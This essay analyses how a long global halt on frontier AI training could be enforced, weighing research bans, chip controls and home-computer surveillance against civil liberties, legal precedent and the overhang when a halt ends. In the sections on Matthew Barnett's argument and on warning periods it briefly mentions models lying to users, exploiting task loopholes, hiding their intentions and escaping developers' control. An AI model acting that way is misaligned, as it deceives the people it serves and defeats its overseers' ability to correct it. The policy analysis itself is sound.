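Even a lawful ban could harm science. Researchers working near the boundary of the ban would probably avoid legitimate topics, as some cryptographers did, and students would learn less about AI. The American Association of University Professors backed Junger in court because his case concerned what a teacher could share with a class. The MIRI draft would forbid teaching banned research.

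Secrecy would also make mistakes in the halt harder to correct. Outsiders can estimate how fast training methods improve because companies and universities publish many of them. If all new methods were secret, only officials could judge whether the danger level was still falling. They could exaggerate the risk to keep their powers, or miss a real one, and independent researchers would struggle to show that they were wrong. Morland made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Judge Warren answered that the public could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a bomb. But in a halt, the technical details would determine which computers people could own.

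Scher and colleagues reply that they are describing what it would take to prevent superintelligence, not recommending research bans in general. They hope that the restrictions can be fairly narrow and do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI." Anyone who thinks that continued progress carries even a 10 percent risk of extinction has good reason to accept the damage such a ban would do. Their case that the ban can be narrow is weaker, because small improvements add up and useful ideas come from other fields. A ban that left most research alone would probably let the danger level keep falling slowly.

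### Watching people instead of machines

The benefit of a research ban can be measured by how long it delays the need for governments to monitor homes. If the danger level starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls 2.5-fold a year, a gaming card would be enough to reach it about five years into the halt, even with hardware frozen. A ban that slowed the fall to 1.2-fold a year would postpone that date to about year 24. If hardware kept improving by 30 percent a year, the same ban would postpone it only from about year four to year ten.

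Restricting research would require several thousand people to report where they work and answer questions from foreign officials, and perhaps 70,000 would have some contact with the system. That is a heavy burden to place on people for work that was legal and admired when they chose it. But far more people own gaming PCs, and inspecting those would involve searching private homes, so a government that had to choose between the two would do better to start with the researchers.

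Restricting research to avoid lowering thresholds becomes a worse trade as AI systems do more of the research. Once an amateur with an open-weight model can find useful improvements, governments can't enforce the ban by watching experts alone. They would also have to monitor the computers that run the models, including the home computers that the ban was meant to leave unmonitored. A research ban would therefore avoid the most surveillance if it began before AI could do much of the research, and some of that time has already passed.

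## Surveillance and civil liberties

People who object to the surveillance used to enforce a long halt may be worried about how many people officials watch, how much they learn about each one, what they stop people from doing, or what a later government could do with the same equipment and powers. A measure can raise one of these concerns much more than another. A register of graphics-card sales would cover millions of people but record very little about each of them. Regular interviews with AI researchers would cover far fewer people but go into their work in detail.

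| Cost | Large data centers | Small firms and labs | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watched | Staff at a few dozen companies | Tens of thousands of researchers, technicians and owners | Everyone with a capable computer, perhaps hundreds of millions |
| What officials learn | Training code, data and power use | Research plans, jobs and contacts | What people run on their computers, and when they are at home |
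| What people can't do | Train frontier models | Keep a large cluster on site, or try new methods freely | Own a powerful computer, or run what they like on it |
| Possible later misuse | Denying computing to rivals | Keeping files on scientists | Searching every home for other banned material |

All four problems get worse as controls extend toward home computers, and the risk of later misuse probably grows most. A government can do little with the power to inspect data centers against people who don't own one. But if software reported what every home computer was doing, a government could use it to look for banned books as easily as for banned training runs.

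Data centers hold some private information. The chips that could train a model also process people's questions about their health or marriages. If inspectors reran some of an operator's jobs to check what the chips were doing, they could end up reading those questions unless the equipment hid them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that technology could make extreme surveillance necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

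Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but other people would rediscover the method, and the government would never find all the materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks it was luck that physics turned out that way.

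The argument has four steps:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely by default. Bostrom sets the bar at the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

2. The default is what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition," which has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that over 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

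3. Milder remedies fail against the worst technologies. Secrets leak, the ingredients may be everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one of them may be enough.

4. General protection therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing, which stops people before they act, and global governance strong enough to make every country take part.

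Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a device he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag." Everyone would wear one around the neck, and it would upload video and audio for AI systems to interpret in real time. If something looked suspicious, an officer would watch the feed and could question the wearer or send police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP, and savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it.

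He doesn't say that anyone should build it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The paper offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against stronger surveillance, and leaves out most of the drawbacks because they are well known. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. The MIRI draft's plan to move chips into monitored buildings, where their owners can use them remotely, is very similar.

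If a gaming card could train a catastrophically dangerous AI, the situation would be close to Bostrom's thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Police would have more time to intervene, since the training might take months or years. But Bostrom notes that preventive policing also depends on how visible the preparations are and whether officers can distinguish them from harmless behavior. A training run on a home computer looks much like any other long calculation.

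Someone violating the halt could cause a catastrophe by accident while trying to get rich from a model they believed was safe. Such profit-seekers far outnumber would-be mass murderers, although ordinary penalties would deter a larger share of the profit-seekers.

Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. Most people don't currently feel that way about running software on a PC, so supporters of a halt would need to change public opinion before they could use his argument.

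His case for acting early is also weaker here. A surveillance system takes years to build, while a black ball might appear within days, so he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Under a halt, governments would probably have years of warning that banned training was becoming possible at home, unless training methods improved suddenly.

### False alarms

Very few home users would be training forbidden models, so even an accurate test would mostly flag innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is an offender is:

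P = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of people who are offenders, s is the share of offenders the test catches, and f is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 million home computers are capable of forbidden training and 100 are doing it. A test catches 99 percent of the offenders and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 offenders and about 200,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in 2,000 is guilty. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in two million.

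If checking each flag took an officer one day, clearing them all would take 1,000 officers about a year, and a new scan would produce new flags. A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms to about 200 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but they probably wouldn't be. Both tests would flag someone who left a computer rendering an animated film for a week, and for the same reason.

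The same test would work much better on data centers. If 5 out of 5,000 sites were cheating, it would flag about ten, half of them correctly, and inspectors could visit all ten in a week. These numbers are invented too. The main advantage is that with so few sites, even a fairly bad test produces a manageable number of false alarms, however common cheating is.

Bostrom expects people to tolerate many errors when they are frightened enough. He thinks there would probably be strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after easily made bombs destroyed a few great cities. The ratio in the example is twenty times worse, and a halt is supposed to work before any such disaster happens.

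A flag need not lead to jail. An officer watching a freedom tag's feed can first ask the wearer for an explanation, and inspectors enforcing a halt could do the same by letter. False alarms would then do much less harm, as long as the officials who received the flags remembered how often the flags were wrong.

### Abuse, lock-in and conformity

Bostrom gives the main objections to his own system. Better surveillance could help a despotic government survive a rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody. People who believe that everything they do is recorded may become cautious and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show a better way.

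Bostrom also quotes a 2013 warning about cameras that the state installs in every home and switches on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and available to anyone who later wanted to misuse them. He accepts that such a system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to use it that way.

He replies that careful design could limit the abuse, and that a system built calmly may be safer than one thrown together in a crisis. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting if the system prevented a catastrophe.

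The argument for building monitoring systems early is persuasive for data center inspections, which would take years to set up and give governments little power over private citizens. It is much less persuasive for monitoring home computers. Surveillance systems tend to be put to new uses, and this would probably happen to one built ten years before any home computer was powerful enough to be dangerous.

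Google's Location History is a recent example, which Google offered to users as a record of where they had been. Police then began to obtain geofence warrants, which require a company to identify the phones near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

Monitoring could do damage by making people conform, even if officials never abused the system. Students might avoid machine learning altogether if an innocent experiment could prompt an inspection. A device that reported only the total amount of computing would deter people less than one that reported what they were running, because it would reveal nothing about their opinions.

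### Searches of the home in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. A court first decides whether the government conducted a search, and then whether the search was reasonable. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning specific grounds for suspicion.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) is the closest precedent for scanning homes from the street for heat from computers. Police pointed a thermal imager at a house, saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, and concluded that the occupant was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. The imager showed no people and could not see through walls, but the Supreme Court held that the police had searched the home. Its rule covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal what officers could once have learned only by going inside.

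Records held by companies used to have much less protection, because the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that people give up their privacy in what they voluntarily share. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone companies' records of where a customer's phone has been. The Court found these records extremely revealing, and it didn't think customers choose to share them in any real sense, since life without a phone is very difficult.

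In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police had Google look for phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. The government argued that tracking phones for such a short period wasn't a search. The Court disagreed, but left an appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

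That unanswered question matters a great deal for enforcing a halt, because scanning homes for forbidden AI training would also begin without a suspect. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) describes two separate opinions that bear on it. Justice Jackson discussed warrants that don't specify closely enough what police may search, and Justice Gorsuch treated the data as the user's personal property. Either approach would strongly support protecting a home computer's log of its own activity.

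### Electricity records

Electricity use is an obvious clue to hidden computing, and American courts have considered two programs that collected or searched such records. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electric utility and installed smart meters that record each home's use every fifteen minutes, and residents could not opt out. Appliances draw power in recognizable patterns, so the records can show when people sleep, eat and go out.

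In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting smart-meter data was a search, and potentially a more intrusive one than in *Kyllo*. But it found the search reasonable because utility employees collected the data to run the grid, and the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. The judges remarked that using too much electricity "is not yet a crime in Naperville." They warned that their conclusion might change if the meters took readings more often or police could see the data more easily.

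The ruling gives little help to officials enforcing a halt, because they would be looking for a crime. They might do better if the law separated monitoring from punishment, so that a suspicious reading could lead to an offer to buy the computer but never to a prosecution. This would make the search easier to defend in court, but it would deter fewer people.

The protection may not last either. Orin Kerr (2018) pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the court's holding applies at least until smart meters come into general public use. If every computer sold routinely reported on itself, the government could argue that reading the reports was not unusual.

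Inspectors enforcing a halt might use electricity data in roughly the way police did in Sacramento, California. For more than a decade, the municipal utility there searched the records of all 650,000 customers for signs of cannabis growing and gave police over 33,000 tips, or about one for every twenty customers. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the threshold for suspicious use fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800. The utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use.

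In one of these false alarms, police targeted a Vietnamese American man whose high electricity use came from medical equipment, according to AsAmNews' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025). He was among the people who sued, and the evidence included text messages in which utility officials noted that some high-use households were Asian.

In November 2025 a state judge ordered the program to end. California law forbids utilities to disclose customers' usage data, with narrow exceptions, and the judge ruled that searching whole zip codes without any report of a crime did not count as an ongoing investigation. The judge rejected a separate claim under the state constitution's search-and-seizure clause. EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, disagrees with that part of the decision. The order therefore rests on a statute, which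 legislators could change if they wanted to enforce a halt.

Finding an AI training run through electricity records would be harder than finding cannabis. A gaming PC drawing 700 watts day and night uses about 500 kilowatt-hours a month, less than a fifth of Sacramento's lower limit. Inspectors would have to look for a steady load instead of a high total, which would require more detailed records. They would also find small office servers, dehumidifiers and more medical equipment.

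The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that even housing inspectors need a warrant if the occupant refuses to let them in. The same decision allowed warrants for inspecting a whole area without evidence against each house, so a government could try to get similar warrants to inspect computers. But the Court was considering hazards like dangerous wiring, and judges might not accept such a warrant for reading someone's files. Businesses have less protection, particularly in closely regulated industries, which could easily come to include data centers. Inspectors in those industries can sometimes enter without a warrant.

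### European law and payment for seized chips

European courts ask more directly whether a measure does too much harm for what it achieves. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with someone's home or private life must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as public safety, and be necessary in a democratic society. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the interference to be proportionate and to leave the essence of the right intact.

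In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records on practically the whole population, with no link to any crime. Requiring reports from every home computer would have much the same defect. In 2020 the court allowed general retention of such records during a serious threat to national security, but only for a limited, renewable period and with independent review. Reporting to enforce a halt could perhaps meet that test for a year, but it would have trouble doing so for thirty, because a government would have to keep showing that the threat was real and that no milder measure would do.

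If the American government confiscated people's hardware, it might have to pay them for it. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that this covers movable goods. Owners would have a weaker claim if Congress banned certain chips as dangerous instead of taking them for public use. When the government banned bump stocks, devices that let rifles fire faster, owners had to destroy them or hand them in without payment, and federal courts rejected their claims for compensation.

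European human rights law also protects possessions and normally requires reasonable payment when a state takes them. Britain paid owners when it banned most handguns in 1997. Governments enforcing a halt should do the same even where the law doesn't require it, since people who expect to be paid have less reason to hide a graphics card.

### The comparison with encryption

In June 2026, after Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, the Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, restated its case against a pause. It doubts that governments would ever trust each other enough to make a pause work, and says an effective one would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide." It also disputes that self-improving AI systems would lead to an all-powerful AI,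 so it sees little benefit to justify that surveillance and control.

The group argues that national security claims repeatedly favor the state over individual freedom, and gives encryption as an example. The US government began treating encryption technology as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep strong encryption away from civilians so it could keep reading their messages. Bostrom, who is much more sympathetic to surveillance, also considers the effort to block strong encryption a failure.

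The comparison with encryption controls is a good guide to what would happen if a halt covered software and ideas, which people can copy easily. It is less useful for large data centers, which can't be sent over the internet and which governments can look for. Encryption had no comparable physical object. The purposes also differ, because officials restricted encryption partly to protect their own access to private messages, whereas a halt would restrict governments' AI projects along with everyone else's.

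Governments might not accept the same limits themselves. An intelligence agency could claim that it needed a better model to find cheaters, just as agencies have claimed a special need to read encrypted messages. The MIRI draft includes foreign inspectors partly to prevent this. A halt without them would deserve much more suspicion.

Policing AI training on home computers raises much the same problem as policing encryption. In both cases the state wants to know what a private person is doing with a general-purpose computer, and strong encryption would help the owner hide it. Bostrom observes that a freedom tag would get around encryption entirely, because its camera could see the screen. Governments that wanted complete control of home computing would therefore have a reason to watch people as well as their machines.

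### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse parts of their agreement, including the centralized chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the current path leads to something worse. They expect a private company, perhaps together with government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might gain unrivaled economic and military power, with little to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. A halt would give societies time to create institutions that could handle such power.

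They also argue that many of the methods aren't new. The American government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

The comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years has good reason to worry more about the people who would control it than about chip inspectors, while someone who thinks it is impossible or a century away would see states gaining new powers for no benefit. The reply also compares the agreement only with nearly unregulated development, and a critic might prefer strict licensing to either. Scher and colleagues reject licensing on the separate ground that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

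A halt would leave today's AI systems running, which can already sort through recordings and messages far faster than any police force. It would stop surveillance technology from gaining the abilities of future models, but a government that wanted something like the freedom tag could try to build it with current ones.

### Safeguards for data centers and homes

To reduce the danger of abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency," in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision.

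An inspector at a data center mainly needs to know whether a training run stayed under the compute limit and used approved methods. Sealed equipment might eventually check both and report only yes or no, without revealing the company's code or its users' messages. Inspectors' authority would also be fairly easy to keep narrow, since a large company has lawyers who will object if inspectors ask for more than the law allows.

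Shared control would give citizens only limited protection against the misuse of surveillance. The United States and China would each have strong reasons to catch the other cheating, but much weaker reasons to protect the other's citizens. If Chinese officials used the tracking of AI researchers to watch political dissidents, they would not violate any limit that Washington needs for its own safety. Independent courts and legislatures in each country would have to protect citizens, and some countries lack them. The draft's promise of asylum for whistleblowers might help a few people.

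The objection that enforcing a halt would be authoritarian is weak when applied to data centers. Inspectors would be monitoring a few very powerful companies, the same ones that might otherwise gain control of a superintelligence. Inspections would reduce the concentration of power more than they add to it, provided that governments also accept inspections of their own data centers.

The safeguards work less well in homes. Transparency reports can list how many computers officials searched, but people whose computers were searched in secret may never find out, so they can't complain. Even though California has a privacy law and active civil-liberties groups, Sacramento's program ran for over a decade before a judge stopped it.

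Technical design could do more to protect privacy. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A future graphics card could similarly keep a private count of its operations and stop at a limit, without reporting anything to officials. But the card would still restrict what its owner could do, whoever set the limit could later lower it for reasons unrelated to the halt, and older cards would have no counter.

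Scher and colleagues don't claim that their reply applies to home computers, which they don't want monitored. A government that could see or stop anything people did on a computer would itself hold an extreme concentration of power, and in a long halt it might keep that power for decades. Control of a superintelligence would probably still be worse, so someone nearly certain of that danger could choose the surveillance. Someone who put the danger at a few percent would have much less reason to, especially if the system sent officers to thousands of innocent homes for every offender and still missed people who kept an old graphics card offline.

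## Whether the growing burden is a reason against a long halt

Governments could keep a halt going while the burden of enforcing it was small and end it when the burden became too great, so a growing burden is not normally a reason to avoid starting one. Someone arguing against starting at all would have to show that governments couldn't end the halt in time, or that a failed halt is worse than no halt. Matthew Barnett argued for both claims in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023).

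### Matthew Barnett's argument

He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. They might also keep extending a temporary halt. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the moratorium became part of a plan to close every plant.

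He expected extensions by default because developers would have to prove that a new system was safe, and a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that anyone could meet that standard within decades.

A country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the reward for defecting there is much smaller. He therefore thought a long halt would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

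The cost of cheating would also keep falling. He inferred from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does that 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. Even if a global ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 percent, ordinary progress might bring them back down in about ten years. Better algorithms come mostly from small experiments and shared papers, so stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing what people usually consider free speech. He tentatively concluded that only a global police state could plausibly keep a halt going for more than a few decades. The damage might also outlast the halt, just as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

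Matthew Barnett would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think the evidence for one was strong enough. He argued that GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow ordinary morality about as well as an adult does. Two years later, Scher and colleagues cited documented cases of models lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. These cases don't show that a catastrophe is imminent, but they make the good behavior of one 2023 model much less reassuring.

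The comparison with tax havens also has a weakness, since a tax haven doesn't risk destroying itself. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a simple model of two rival countries. Suppose one of them puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Racing then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is also racing, but raises it by 40 points if the rival is holding back. A government that believed these numbers would have good reason to keep to the agreement as long as its rival did. But the model doesn't apply to leaders who think the danger is imaginary, and a halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of leader.

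One commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay objected that people and states would almost certainly give up a halt before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. The commenter is probably right about democracies, where voters could end the halt. That makes a global police state less likely but an abandoned halt more likely, so what happens when a halt ends matters a great deal.

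### The jump when a halt ends

During a halt, researchers may keep finding better methods and factories may keep making chips, but nobody is allowed to combine them in a large training run. If governments then lifted the limit, developers could start such a run immediately. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

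Matthew Barnett argued that an overhang could trap governments in a halt. The longer the halt lasted, the larger the jump in AI capabilities would be when it ended. Because this jump would be foreseeable, governments would hesitate to lift the halt, and each extension would make the next one seem more necessary. Meanwhile, the enforcement burden would keep growing.

Suppose a halt caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP for ten years, while the world keeps enough chips for runs of 10^26 FLOP. At the middle rate of progress, 2.5-fold a year, training methods would become about 9,500 times more efficient over the decade. A developer who could use all the chips and the improved methods on the first day after the halt would gain as much as from a 950,000-fold increase in training compute. If research restrictions had held progress to 1.2-fold a year, the gain would be about 620-fold.

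These figures are upper limits. AI Impacts describes two extremes. After a halt, developers might catch up to where they would have been without it, or they might resume progress at the old rate. AI Impacts expects something in between. Developers might not catch up fully because a training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the same team has recently done one of 10^27, and because a halt takes away revenue, staff and better AI tools that would have sped up research. History is little help in choosing between the two models. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s largely stopped the building of battleships, and navies grew enormously after the treaties lapsed, but the obvious reason was a world war.

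The jump also depends on how the halt ends. A limit might end suddenly because it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it out of fear of a rival's progress. AI Impacts recommends planning for the period afterwards, for example by raising the limit gradually and auditing training runs for safety.

A gradual rise works only while governments can still enforce the ceiling. If they waited until home computers could train dangerous models, they would have no control over how quickly the halt ended. Matthew Barnett's trap is therefore most serious for governments that keep extending a halt until enforcement fails. Governments could reduce the jump by keeping fewer chips and restricting research, which would also make the halt easier to enforce.

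### Acting before controls weaken

Peter Barnett of MIRI considers many of the same trends in *The Closing Window* and concludes that governments should act early. He lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
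| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference | Training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; shifts in world power | AI companies' influence; refusal of foreign inspection; weak enforcement |

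Dangerous models are hard to get rid of because they are easy to copy. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on a few, so inspectors would have to start monitoring small clusters.

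Peter Barnett recommends measures short of a halt. He says governments should find the AI chips that already exist and encourage small buyers to rent computing in the cloud instead of owning it. New chips should work only if they can securely prove their location. Export controls should keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later. He also wants governments to fund better monitoring technology and require developers to report what their models can do. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their large data centers are.

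These measures apply to companies and data centers, so they avoid the worst problems of home surveillance. They would be useful even if no halt followed. They also make sense because there may be no clear warning when it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model can automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor.

But this argument works better against waiting, which Dickens also criticized, than against worries about the burden in year twenty of a halt. Starting early leaves fewer stray chips to find, though methods still improve afterwards. Peter Barnett himself thinks holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

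### How much time a weakening halt buys

A halt can be worth having even if it can't last. Suppose that without one, developers would train a catastrophically dangerous model in T years. The largest training runs grow by a factor of c each year, and the danger level falls by a factor of a. If a halt freezes the size of the largest run but does nothing about methods, the wait becomes:

T × (ln c + ln a) / ln a

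*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute used in the largest runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, which makes c about 4. If the danger level falls threefold a year, the freeze multiplies the remaining time by about 2.3, so a danger five years away would be delayed to about eleven years away.

The table also shows what happens if governments cut the largest run to a hundredth of its present size, which is roughly what the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would do. All figures are in years.

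| Time to danger without a halt | Frozen, 3× yearly fall | Cut to 1/100, 3× yearly fall | Frozen, 10× yearly fall | Cut to 1/100, 10× yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 | 27 | 16 | 18 |

If the danger is only a year away, freezing training runs at their current size gains very little. Most of the benefit comes from reducing them below that size, which is much harder politically because it forbids something companies already do.

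The table uses the same rate of improvement in methods with and without a halt, which is too pessimistic. If the danger is five years off without a halt, and a halt slows the yearly fall in the computing needed from threefold to 2.5-fold, a freeze postpones the danger to almost fourteen years from now instead of eleven.

The calculation also assumes that everybody obeys the limit. Carlsmith estimates how soon a cheat could catch up with a leader who had stopped, using an older estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months. A cheat with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. At the middle rate, they would take about two and a half years and five years, respectively.

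If governments can't check whether their rivals are secretly improving their methods, each can foresee that the halt will eventually fail. Carlsmith worries that they would then trust each other less, abandon the agreement early or never sign it. A halt that could technically hold for eight years might therefore last only four. This is the best reason to doubt that a temporary halt would provide as much time as the arithmetic suggests.

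The value of the extra years depends on how people use them. Matthew Barnett points out that delay postpones the wealth and medical progress that AI could bring. Carlsmith agrees that waiting has a downside, since about 0.75 percent of people die each year and civilization faces perhaps a 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence would end both risks, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades.

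### What would happen without a halt

Without a halt, home computers would also become able to train dangerous models, and sooner. If the danger level starts at 10^26 FLOP, that date would come about four years earlier at the recent tenfold rate than at the middle rate. Governments would then face the same choice about monitoring homes. They could face it even earlier if a company trained a dangerous model in a data center and then released its parameters or had them stolen.

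Without a halt, however, somebody else would already have much better AI by the time more people could afford a given ability. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient training. A given ability costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by 2021 the leading developers had moved on to harder problems.

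Leading developers therefore tend to encounter dangerous abilities first. If they test their models properly and tell governments what they find, there is time to prepare before the same abilities reach criminals or careless companies. A developer can use a strong model to find security flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. Governments can require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

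A halt would shorten this warning period. Pilz and colleagues show that when a technology reaches a performance ceiling, the leaders can't pull further ahead and everyone else catches up. For example, computers could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so further spending barely improved the results. A halt creates the same kind of ceiling by law. The best legal model stays at the same level, while secret groups get closer to it and may eventually pass it. Defenders would still have far more chips and could run many copies of the permitted models, but those models wouldn't get much better.

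Inspectors could recover some of the warning by testing models trained just below the 10^24 FLOP limit. A gaming card running for two years can do about an eightieth of that computation, so at the middle rate these tests would reveal a danger nearly five years before a single card could reproduce it. They would give no such lead over a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, which could do an equally large run in two years.

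The MIRI draft's list of approved methods would also make these tests less informative. A secret group could use discoveries that aren't on the list, so tests of legal models would underestimate what the group could build. Governments could let one closely guarded laboratory try new methods and slightly larger training runs, to learn what cheaters might soon be able to do. But the laboratory would be doing the research that the halt was meant to prevent, and its discoveries might leak. If American and Chinese officials shared its results, each government would suspect the other of passing them to a secret program.

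The early warning that unrestricted development provides is also useful only if people survive the first dangerous model. The warning would help a lot with a model that makes cyberattacks easier, but much less with one that escapes its developers' control, because the developers could hardly rely on that model for defense. Even if the leading developer recognized the danger and refused to build such a model, cheaper training would eventually let someone less careful build it.

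### Shorter halts and stronger defenses

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, supports restraint but doesn't expect it to last for decades. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years, as long as it tightened its compute limits as algorithms improved. He considers secret algorithmic research a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a halt of several decades. He thinks monitoring such research thoroughly enough to be confident would require much scarier surveillance than controlling chips would.

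He would prefer a series of safety standards to one long stop. Developers would have to meet a standard before each new step, and governments would reconsider the requirements as they learned more. If illegal projects were catching up, it might make sense to accept a lower standard, because holding back the most careful developer would no longer prevent the danger.

How long a halt needs to last depends on what researchers do in the meantime. Carlsmith would have AI systems do much of the alignment research, so even a few years could be very productive. Yudkowsky and Soares would first make some people smarter than today's greatest scientists, then have those people work on the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. A halt that collapsed after six years might therefore have been long enough for Carlsmith's plan but not for theirs.

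A fixed end date would limit how long governments could keep their emergency powers. Matthew Barnett considers a brief halt much less objectionable than an indefinite one, though he isn't sure its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. But companies would know exactly when to have chips and plans ready for an enormous training run. Raising the compute limit slowly, on a schedule, would reduce that problem. Governments might still extend the halt, as Germany's three-month moratorium showed.

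They could also agree in advance on a burden they would never impose. For example, a treaty could forbid lowering the hardware limit below one H100-equivalent, which would exempt nearly all gaming PCs. At the middle rate, the limit would fall from sixteen H100-equivalents to one in three years if the danger level began at 10^24 FLOP, or in eight years if it began at 10^26. This rule would protect people's homes, but it would also let everyone estimate when the halt would stop working.

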